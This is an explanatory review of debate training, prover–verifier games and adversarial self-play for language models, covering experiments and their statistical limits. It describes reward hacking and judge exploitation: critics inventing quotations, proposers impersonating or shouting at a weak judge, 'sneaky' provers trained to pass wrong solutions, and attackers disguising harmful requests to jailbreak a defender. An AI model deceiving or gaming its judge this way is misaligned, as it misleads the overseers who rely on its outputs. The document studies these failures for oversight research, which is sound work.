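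Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe this as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, but consider exploitation of the judge an open problem. Their own experiments, which involved no training, suggest that the choice of judge matters. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent and GPT-5.2's from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall was not statistically significant. Kenton and colleagues' result with one judge model may therefore not hold for another.

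### How certain the gain is

The comparison pools three baseline runs, four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, and one RLVR run. Kenton and colleagues found the peak of each run, combined the test results around the peaks, and calculated a 99.87 per cent probability that debate's peak accuracy was higher than the baseline's.

The paper's appendix warns that this figure is overconfident. The calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent, but they tend to succeed or fail together because some problems are much harder than others. The published margins imply that the 2.1-point gain is about three standard errors. If the solutions carried only a quarter as much information as independent ones, the gain would be 1.5 standard errors and the probability about 93 per cent.

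The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs, and the researchers located and measured each peak on the same problems. A run that stays near its maximum for longer has more chances of a lucky high score, which may slightly favour debate. The 45 per cent figure is rougher still, because one end of the gap comes from a single run. The baseline's later decline does not depend on the choice of peak, so it is stronger evidence for debate than the difference between the peaks.

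### Weaker judges and dishonest critics

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under fifty words, so it could no longer solve most problems unaided. The baseline proposer soon learned to fool it. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and letting the proposer answer the critic slowed it further. With this rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge was almost the same as under the normal judge without a rebuttal. In preliminary tests, adding a rebuttal brought no benefit with the normal judge.

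The arguments were poor. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. In rebuttals, the proposer resorted to bold type, capitals and accusations. Kenton and colleagues explain in a blog post that they would deploy only the proposer's first turn, so they mostly do not mind what the critic does as long as the solutions improve. They compare its role to that of a defence attorney who argues just as hard whether or not the client is guilty. They admit that demanding a verdict in capital letters falls short of this ideal.

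In another experiment, prompts told the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer and the critic to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict. The proposer gradually stopped following its instruction, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge kept believing some of them. Peak accuracy still roughly matched that of ordinary debate with the same judge. As in the MATS project, proposals improved even though the critic often misled the judge. But misalignment induced by a prompt is mild, and Kenton and colleagues did not test a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training.

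### Matching proposers and critics from nearby checkpoints

A flat win rate in self-play may mean that neither player is learning, or that both are changing at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues used cross-play to distinguish the two. In a run that limited critiques to 100 words, they matched saved proposers against critics from the same point in training, 5 per cent of the run earlier, and 5 per cent later.

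They plotted the results as a heatmap, with the proposer's age across the columns, the critic's age down the rows, and colour showing the proposer's win rate. A rising win rate along a row means that the proposer is improving against the same critic, and a falling win rate down a column means that the critic is improving against the same proposer. Proposers improved until about 40 per cent of the way through training, when accuracy also levelled off. Critics improved until about 25 per cent. After that, the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycling.

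Real progress explains the early gains better than a cycle does, because accuracy was rising at the same time. The gains alone could have come from a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors, where each new version beats the one before. The later results are good evidence against a fast cycle, in which newer proposers would keep gaining on slightly older critics, but weaker evidence against a slow one. If a cycle took half the run to complete, play might change too little over 5 per cent of the run to stand out from the noise.

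The heatmap also can't show the kind of forgetting seen in AlphaStar's self-play agent, because no late critic played an early proposer. More importantly, every opponent in the heatmap came from the same training run. Nobody trained a fresh critic against the frozen final proposer, or a fresh proposer against the final critic, so the exploitability of both is unknown. Win rates could be stable because the players reached an equilibrium, or because both stopped exploring and shared the same blind spots. KataGo still had blind spots after nine rounds of adversarial training.

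The critic probably could have learned more. Kenton and colleagues also trained it in two other ways, using the known answers and solutions from a frozen proposer. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. These rewards are not directly comparable with those in debate, but the results suggest that the critic's main difficulty was persuading this judge of the truth rather than finding it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge tended to stick to its initial verdict.

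### Stability through a word limit

All the stable runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. A critic that went over the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. There was no such limit on the critic's private reasoning or the proposer's solution.

Without the word limit, critiques became much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour longer arguments, right or wrong, and the critic had the advantage of seeing the solution before writing. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. The three limits gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game.

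The researchers stabilized training by changing the game, and they did not need past opponents or exploiters. A population would probably not have solved this problem, because PSRO and league training also keep a critic that wins by fooling the judge.

An objection to a subtle error in a long proof may need more than the 150 words the critic is allowed, and training can't reward the critic for an objection that doesn't fit. Even a perfect equilibrium of the restricted game could leave such errors undetected. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for other rules, or stronger judges, that would allow longer critiques with less hacking.

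### A tree of sampled debates

Kenton and colleagues offer only one sentence of evidence that the critic must keep learning. It describes preliminary experiments in which runs that used frozen critics, or that allowed draws, did about as well as the baseline or worse. Kenton and colleagues give no figures and do not say which models served as frozen critics.

Arcadia Alignment studied the same question without training any models. It imitated training with *best-of-n* selection, which samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. For each problem, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some experiments, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A judge scored every complete debate by estimating the probability that the solution was right.

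The result is a small game tree, in which the researchers can strengthen the proposer and critic separately. If a pool contains N responses, ranked from 1 for the lowest score to N for the highest, the probability that best-of-n picks the response with rank i is

P(i) = (i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that none of the n draws ranks above i, and the second is the probability that they all rank below it. The same formula works for the critic with the ranking reversed, because a lower score from the judge is better for the critic.

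The table shows the judge's scores for an example tree with three solutions and two critiques of each. The last two columns give each solution's value against each of two critics. The unselected critic gives either critique with equal probability, while the best-of-two critic gives the more damaging one three quarters of the time.

| Solution | No critique | First critique | Second critique | Unselected critic | Best-of-two critic |
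|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| B (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| C (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Next, the proposer chooses the better of two solutions. With no critique, B ranks first and A second, so the proposer picks the right solution with probability (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 1/3, the same as choosing at random. With an unselected critic, A ranks first and the probability rises to 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. The stronger critic lowers every value but leaves the order unchanged, so accuracy stays at 5/9.

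A stronger critic helps only if it changes the ranking. If B scored 0.95 after one critique and 0.50 after the other, its value against the unselected critic would be 0.725, and it would rank above A. Against the best-of-two critic, its value would drop to about 0.61, below A's 0.65, and accuracy would rise from 1/3 to 5/9.

### What improving the critic added

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker model, as judge. They covered 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proof, chosen because Sonnet solved them at most 60 per cent of the time. When the proposer simply selected for the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about 20 points on the visual puzzles but fell on the programming problems, even as the judge's approval increased there.

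Adding a critic removed this overfitting on the programming problems and also improved accuracy on the formal proofs. Choosing the best of ten critiques gave almost the same proposer accuracy as using unselected critiques. Rebuttals raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, and selecting the best rebuttals again made little difference. The general pattern was the same with other debaters and judges.

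Results on individual problems differed from the average. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, mainly by finding an input for which the program gave the wrong answer. It did harm on one problem, because even the strongest critic could not find such an input.

One successful critique shows that the selection can reward a false calculation when it happens to support the right verdict. A program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. For a walk starting at the centre of a tree with two branches of length one, the formula gives 6. The critique said that the correct number was 4, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero. Both numbers are wrong. The true average is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other.

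### The limits and cost of the method

Arcadia Alignment does not claim to have shown that training a critic is useless. As selection becomes stronger, the result depends on fewer of the 50 critiques, so the estimates become noisier just as a real effect should become larger. With rebuttals, critic selection seemed to help slightly on the programming problems, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell whether the effect was real.

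Best-of-n is also a weak substitute for training. Choosing the best of ten critiques can make any given critique at most ten times as likely. A style of argument that the model uses once in a thousand critiques would appear in no more than 1 per cent of the selected ones, whereas reinforcement learning could make it the norm. Selection also works on each problem separately, so it cannot reproduce a trick that a model learns on some problems during training and then applies to all the others.

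The full tree takes about 52,500 debater calls per problem, which cost about $500, plus $3 for the judge. For 28 problems, the total is about $14,000. One problem costs as much as two of the MATS project's 100-step training runs, though Sonnet is a far more expensive model. Most of the cost comes from the rebuttals, because a tree with just solutions and critiques needs only 2,550 calls. To save money, Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' private reasoning. Critics then often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, and by then the judge might no longer trust them.

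### Why the findings on frozen critics may differ

The two results may both be right, since the experiments differed in several ways that affect how useful a frozen critic is.

How far the proposer could adapt probably matters most. During a long training run, a proposer that always faces the same critic can learn which mistakes that critic misses, much as a board or card game player can learn to beat one fixed opponent without becoming good in general. Selecting among 50 existing solutions gives the proposer much less opportunity to adapt in this way. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic might start to matter once the proposer has overfitted to the original one.

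Training the critic would give it a larger advantage over a frozen one when the same trick works on many problems, because a frozen critic that did not know how to expose the trick would keep missing it, while a critic in training could learn to expose it. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the trick of impersonating the judge spread to nearly every solution. They also found that rewards from a judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than rewards from an answer checker did. One explanation they offer is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

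The critics may also have differed in strength. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested untrained critics with five pairs of debater and judge. On the paper's main measure, a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But Sonnet was much stronger than its judge, whereas Google DeepMind's debater began slightly below its judge at solving the problems. If the frozen critics were about as capable as that debater, they may not have helped the judge much.

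The critics' instructions could matter too. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede. Kenton and colleagues' default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and the critic often conceded early in training. It learned to stop, but a frozen critic with the same prompt would have kept conceding, including to wrong solutions whose errors it missed.

Finally, the score for Arcadia Alignment's unselected critic was an average over 50 critiques, which is much steadier than a score from one critique. A follow-up analysis found that averaging over more critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the most damaging ones added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. In Google DeepMind's training, each solution received only one critique. The resulting noise would partly average out over a long run, but it could still slow the proposer's learning.

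To test directly whether a critic needs to keep learning, developers could train proposers in the same way against three critics: the untrained model, a frozen copy of the final critic from an earlier debate run, and a critic that keeps learning. If the frozen critic worked as well as the one that kept learning, developers could train a critic once and reuse it. If it worked well at first and accuracy then fell, the proposer would have learned to get around it, and the critic would need to keep adapting.

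## Provers and verifiers trained in alternating rounds

Prover–verifier training also trains the judge, which Google DeepMind kept frozen in its debate training. A *prover* argues for an answer, and a *verifier*, usually a much smaller model, learns which arguments to accept by training on questions with known answers. The game is not zero-sum, because both players gain when the verifier accepts a true answer, but only the prover gains when the verifier accepts a false one. Robinson's theorem about fictitious play therefore does not apply, and the outcome of training depends partly on which player adapts to which.

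### Who moves first

In a leader–follower game, or *Stackelberg game*, the leader commits to a policy and the follower plays a best response to it. The leader anticipates that response and picks the policy that will do best against it. Training can approximate a follower by giving one player more updates or a higher learning rate. If the verifier takes many steps for each small step by the prover, it can get close to a best response before the prover changes again.

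Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced these games in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) and asked which order of play gives useful equilibria. Each question has a yes-or-no answer. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whatever the correct answer is. A useful verifier is *complete*, meaning that some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no. The table covers games in which both players fix their policies before they see the question, as trained networks do.

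| Who chooses a policy first | Is every equilibrium useful? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Yes | – |
| Both at once | No | The verifier ignores the prover, so the prover has no reason to send anything informative |
| Prover | No | The prover withholds all information |

The proofs assume that a complete and sound verifier exists among the policies the verifier can choose.

### Why a fast-learning verifier can still work

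On one task, Anil and colleagues updated the verifier five times for each prover update. This makes the verifier the follower, which is the order that fails in the table, but it worked here because the prover did not anticipate the verifier's response.

In a simplified version of the task, the prover sees a bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and wants the verifier to guess 1. It can send the bit's true value or a blank, but never the false value. Suppose it sends a blank half the time. The verifier's best response is to believe any value it receives and to guess 1 half the time when it receives a blank. If the prover takes these responses as fixed, it does better to reveal every 1 and hide every 0. But then a blank can only mean 0, so the verifier learns to guess 0 when it receives one. The result is a sound protocol, in which the verifier guesses 1 only when it is shown a 1. Anil and colleagues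 prove that gradient descent reaches this protocol if the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

A prover that anticipated the verifier's learning would behave differently. If it reveals the 1s, the verifier can infer the 0s, and the prover's logarithmic loss becomes very large when the verifier is sure of a 0. Sending only blanks keeps the verifier at 50 per cent, for a loss of 0.69 per question. Anil and colleagues prove that under gradient descent such a prover ends up sending only blanks. The form of the loss matters, since a prover rewarded by the probability of acceptance would average ½ with either strategy. Ordinary policy-gradient training is closer to the successful case, because each update treats the other player as fixed.

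Anil and colleagues also tested how exploitable the verifier was by freezing it, then either training the prover further or optimising the messages directly. In one task, the prover had to point the verifier to a small coloured cross in an image, but the verifier could look at only part of the image. The verifier's precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, was 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A verifier that had trained with a cooperative prover had a precision of zero on both tests. But the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and these figures come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs. Training can evidently find a robust verifier, but a developer would need to run the same tests to know when it had done so.

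### OpenAI's helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models at OpenAI. Both players came from the GPT-4 family, but the main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The players trained on separate halves of a set of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

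In each round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover, prompted to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", was then trained with PPO against that verifier. Its reward was highest when the verifier gave a high score to a correct solution from the helpful prover or an incorrect solution from the sneaky one.

The verifier trained on equal shares of solutions from the starting prover and the provers of all previous rounds, with as many correct as incorrect solutions from each. Its training therefore resembles fictitious play, since the verifier approximates a best response to an equal mixture of past opponents. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work, explains that the purpose is to make a trick that worked in one round fail in the next, so the prover has to find another.

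The prover, by contrast, trained only against the current verifier. Both models returned to their starting weights at the start of every round, as AlphaStar's main exploiters did after each copy was stored. The sneaky prover is therefore in effect a new exploiter each round, while the verifier's training data still includes old attacks. The prover's lack of training against old verifiers may do little harm if training finds a sound verifier, because no trick would work on that verifier and it would not need to randomise.

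The verifier can also succeed without checking any mathematics, by learning to recognise differences in style between helpful and sneaky solutions. Anil and colleagues call such a difference the prover's "tell". Kirchner and colleagues saw this with a reward that gave a fixed penalty to any solution that did not fit its role, however convincing it was. The two roles quickly developed distinct styles, which a very small classifier could tell apart throughout training, and the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool. Their main method instead penalised any solution with a below-average verifier score, so convincing the verifier took priority over fitting the role. With this reward, the small classifier did little better than guessing by the last round.

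### How robust and readable the results were

The sneaky prover needed more training in each successive round to find convincing wrong solutions. Because this prover shared its weights with the helpful prover, Kirchner and colleagues also tested the frozen verifiers by training separate sneaky provers to attack them, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by compute. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks for several more rounds.

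These tests measure exploitability under a stated budget, and the debate projects had no such tests. But Kirchner and colleagues chose the mixture of past provers partly because robustness rose under it, so the rise is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. They also acknowledge that other attacks might succeed.

Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the smallest verifier may be unable to check solutions at all, and that a prover of equal size can more easily predict its verifier's mistakes. They could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

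To measure whether people could follow the solutions, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one and collected 15,983 judgements. Training a prover only for correct answers had made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI, contractors made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did with less optimised solutions. When the prover was trained through the game instead, the final helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, but its accuracy rose only half as much as with training for correctness alone. They call this lost accuracy a *legibility tax*.

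In a pilot study, ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. This could mean that attacks on a small model also work on people, but fatigue could also explain it. The main study is better evidence, although judging schoolwork in 45 seconds only roughly resembles supervising an advanced system with more time.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

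The tax may arise because the same text has to both find the answer and explain it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, divide the work between two models. They first train a solver only for correctness and freeze it. A *translator* then rewrites each solution to make it easier to check. A faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator sees the true answer and argues for a different one.

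The solver and translators were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. As in OpenAI's experiments, both players restarted from their original weights in every round, and the verifier trained on solutions from all rounds so far. But each round supplied twice as much of the data as the round before, so after eight rounds about half came from the newest translators and only 3 per cent from those of round 4. In Heinrich and Silver's poker experiments, this kind of averaging did not reach equilibrium.

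| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, but the design nearly guarantees this. The translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to repeat it, which it did 99.8 per cent of the time. The comparison also exaggerates the benefit, because the accuracy gap in Kim and Lee's reproduction was much larger than in OpenAI's experiment, where they put accuracy at about 60 per cent with the game and 80 per cent without it. They stopped the reproduction at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up, and they suggest that the lack of separate reasoning before the proof may have lowered accuracy.

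The translations need to be easy to check, but Kim and Lee did not test this with people. In one discouraging example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The final faithful translator works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. The faithful version became shorter by dropping the one step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

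### Comparing protocols on buggy code

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares several ways for a verifier to use provers. In the table, theoretical power is the class of problems an ideal verifier could settle. NP contains problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs, and NEXP allows exponentially long proofs.

| Protocol | Where the verifier gets its information | Theoretical power |
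|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | One message from one prover | NP |
| Debate | Two opposed provers over several turns | PSPACE |
| Interactive proof | Questions to one prover over several turns | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover proof | Questions to two provers that cannot communicate | NEXP |

They also show that Anil and colleagues' result for verifiers that move first depends on restricting the players' strategies. Their interactive protocol restores the link between equilibria and valid proofs by judging the verifier on the question it handles worst instead of on its average performance. In theory, the prover should then learn faster than the verifier, and the verifier's updates should account for how the prover will react. Calculating that reaction exactly is impractical for a large network, and the experiments used neither method.

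The main experiment used programming problems, each with one correct solution and one containing a subtle bug. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. Training used *expert iteration*, which fine-tunes each model on the transcripts in which it earned a reward. In each of eight rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day restarted from the original models and trained them on the successful transcripts from all rounds so far. Both players therefore learned from games against all past opponents, unlike in OpenAI's scheme. But imitating past successes is not a best response, and neither was Arnesen and colleagues' preference training.

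The interactive and multi-prover protocols improved accuracy the most, by around 11 per cent over a verifier trained alone. Debate gained less because its verifier rejected too many programs. Hammond and Adam-Day mainly attribute this to it being easier to point to one bug than to show that there are none. Expert iteration made the bias worse because it kept only correct verdicts. If a verifier rejects four out of five programs regardless of quality, four out of five of its correct verdicts are also rejections, so it trains mostly on rejections instead of the balance it should learn.

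To correct this, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's verdict with the true one in a share of the transcripts, starting at 80 per cent and falling to zero. Under every protocol, the verifier was then wrong in all ten attempts on fewer problems, and debate did particularly well on this measure. The verifier trained alone also became much more accurate. The original ranking therefore partly reflects how well each protocol worked with one training method. The ten attempts were against the provers from the verifier's own training, so they do not measure how easily a new prover could exploit it.

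### Prover–estimator debate with a small model

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reverse the order that Anil and colleagues recommend. The prover leads, and the estimator, which assigns probabilities to the prover's sub-claims, follows. They construct a good estimator by querying a fixed prover many times, so the prover must commit to a policy first. Under the theorem's conditions, an honest prover is guaranteed a positive average reward whatever the estimator does, so leading does not give the prover a reason to withhold information. They recommend several estimator updates for each prover update.

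Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails*, using QuALITY reading-comprehension questions. They trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, updating the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, for up to 100 iterations. The estimator learned to minimise the *Brier score*, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). The prover learned by policy gradients with a KL penalty. A larger language model, standing in for a human, judged whether the final sub-claims were true.

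Neither player clearly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat. Runs with models of 3 billion and 8 billion weights did not show stable learning either. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-weight model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near one half at every level.

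Guan and Hou's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the failure comes from a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and gradient-based training, and not from scale. The flat KL divergence means that the prover had barely moved from its starting point, so it had not converged to any equilibrium. It was updated once every five iterations, for at most 20 updates in total. Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

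Their listed limitations also include scale, shallow debates and no direct training in writing good sub-claims. The 8-billion-weight run took four days for 120 iterations, so it was hardly a test of long training. The language-model oracle's verdicts were noisy, and vague or irrelevant sub-claims made them noisier, so both players learned from unreliable rewards. The estimator was also trained for calibration rather than on the protocol's zero-sum reward, although its role in the theory is to give accurate probabilities.

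The experiment shows that updating the follower more often is not enough. Five updates for each prover update brought Anil and colleagues' tiny verifier close to a best response on a simple task. Here, a hundred updates did not produce a reliable estimator, so the prover never faced the opponent the theory assumes. Guan and Hou sensibly propose starting with final claims that a program can check exactly, training the estimator alone until it is well calibrated, and only then letting the prover learn. If the prover still failed to improve with a larger model and many more updates, their claim of a structural mismatch would be much more convincing.

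## Language models in other adversarial games

Few debate or prover–verifier experiments have changed only the training opponent, but researchers have done this in other games between language models. In board and card games, the rules decide who wins, so a player cannot win by fooling a judge. In safety games, one model tries to provoke another into a harmful response, and a fallible third model judges the outcome.

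### Self-play in three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with three cards) and a simple negotiation game. One set of weights played both sides, and a prompt assigned the role. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

Their policy-gradient method uses *role-conditioned advantage estimation*. As in the MATS project, each role has its own average reward as a baseline, but here it is a running average b, kept separately for each game and updated with every new reward R:

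b ← αb + (1 − α)R

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight past results keep.

Without the separate averages, the model stopped reasoning before making its moves. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within the first 200 training steps, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent. With them, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40 to 47 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates. Debaters could deteriorate in the same way, and their win rates would not show it if both sides got worse together.

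Models also trained against fixed opponents. Training collapsed when the opponent made random moves, while models trained against a fixed language model improved at first and then levelled off. The table compares training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite with self-play.

| Training step | Trained against Gemini: win rate against Gemini | Self-play: win rate against itself 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
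| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues take the first column as a sign that the model was exploiting one opponent and the second as a sign of continued learning, but neither column is enough to show this. A model that was improving in general would also win more often against Gemini, and a model that had stopped learning would win half its games against its earlier self. A self-play model that always won 51.7 per cent of games against its version from 16 steps earlier would beat the starting model 84 per cent of the time at step 384 if its gains added up, but it might do no better than the starting model if they were cyclic.

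Tests against outside opponents are better evidence of progress. Over six games, including three it had not trained on, the self-play model's average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 18.7 to 59.5 per cent. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model achieved a similar 57.6 per cent. Neither figure measures exploitability, which a program could calculate exactly for tic-tac-toe or a single hand of Kuhn poker.

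### Opponents of different strengths

The opponents in SPIRAL differed both in strength and in whether they kept learning, but *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) varied only their strength. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model played six board, card and dice games against a random player, a copy of itself, or a tree search that ran between 5 and 1,000 simulations. The researchers then trained the model on the recorded games. The copy did not change during play, so "self-play" here means playing a fixed opponent of equal strength.

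The SCO-PAL method scores each move by how often players who made it in the same position went on to win. The model first imitates moves that score above 50 per cent. A second stage of training makes good moves more probable and bad moves less probable.

Before training, the model won 56.6 per cent of its games against the random player and 5.4 per cent against the strongest search. Training the model on games against a copy of itself gave the best results. These games contained the most distinct moves and the most even balance of good and bad ones, whereas almost every move looks bad against a much stronger player. Results got worse when records from games against the weakest search were duplicated to match the number and balance of moves in self-play, so duplicates were evidently no substitute for new positions.

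Training raised the model's average win rate against four test opponents from 32.2 to 50.1 per cent, and the trained model averaged 54.8 per cent against GPT-4. But it won only 10.6 per cent against the strongest search opponent, losing every game of Connect Four and Nim. Because the players took turns moving first, an equilibrium player would have expected to score at least half, so the trained model was about as exploitable in those two games as a player can be.

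Zhang and colleagues also tried training over several rounds, using an earlier version of the model as the opponent. The win rate rose at first but dipped in the third round, which they attribute to overfitting. Each round used only one earlier version, so the result is weak evidence about how well training against a pool of past opponents would work.

### One model as attacker and defender

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to safety training. In its system, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to make it look harmless, or a harmless one to make it look harmful. The defender responds without seeing the attacker's reasoning, and a classifier judges whether the request and the response were harmful and whether the defender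 refused. The defender is rewarded for giving harmless responses, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker receives the opposite reward. Both players also receive a small reward for using the required format, and the attacker receives another for keeping the request's original intent.

An attacker trained against a fixed defender soon came to rely on a single tactic, which made up 86.3 per cent of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30 per cent in self-play. This attacker also kept the intent of the original request only about 60 per cent of the time. A proposer trained only against such an attacker would face very few kinds of objection.

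The next table compares defenders built from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The attack columns give the share of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful response on two standard test sets, WildJailbreak and HarmBench. The last column gives each defender's win rate against GPT-4o in following ordinary instructions.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Harmless requests answered | Ordinary instructions |
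|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks, with imitation | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with imitation | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Rewarding only safety made the model worse at following ordinary instructions. Training it to also imitate the original model's responses fixed this but reduced some of the safety gained in self-play. Self-play took 44 to 48 per cent longer than training on fixed attacks when neither used imitation.

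The defender did not seem to be merely exploiting its classifier. When the researchers trained with a different classifier and tested with the original one, eight of eleven safety measures improved further. A classifier can probably also recognise a harmful response more easily than it can judge a debate about a question it cannot answer.

The defender was less robust against attacks unlike those in its training. It had trained only on single requests, and an automated attacker that planned conversations over several turns still succeeded on 66 per cent of 50 harmful goals, down from 76 per cent before training. As with the poker programs, giving the opponent more options revealed weaknesses a narrower test would have missed.

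### A guarantee that depends on equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. In the idealised game, an unsafe response scores −1 for the defender, a refusal 0, and any other safe response between 0 and 1. Suppose some prompt gets an unsafe response at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so its equilibrium strategy must already give the defender a score of −1. But the defender could then score 0 by refusing every prompt, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

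The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, a limitation stated in the paper's appendix. "Safe" also means only safe according to the reward model. The proof treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually sample their responses. With sampling, the argument guarantees only that the average reward for each prompt is at least zero.

For example, suppose the defender's best response to the attacker's usual prompts is to refuse, which scores 0. Some other prompt might get an excellent response half the time and an unsafe one the other half, which also averages 0. The attacker has no incentive to switch to this prompt, and as long as the attacker never sends it, the defender gains nothing by fixing its response. At equilibrium, the defender can therefore still respond unsafely to some prompts half the time.

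### Separate models and a different reward

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to using one model as both attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender, and that training one set of weights for opposite goals may interfere with both. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models and updates both at every step, because they consider alternating updates inefficient and potentially unstable. *MAGIC* (2026) also uses separate models but freezes one while the other learns. The set-up in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) updates the attacker twice for each defender update.

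They also reject a zero-sum reward. If the attacker scored whenever the defender did badly, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish. Instead, it scores when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. A similar change might suit debate. A critic's reward could depend on naming a specific error as well as on the proposer losing, though someone would then have to judge whether the error was real.

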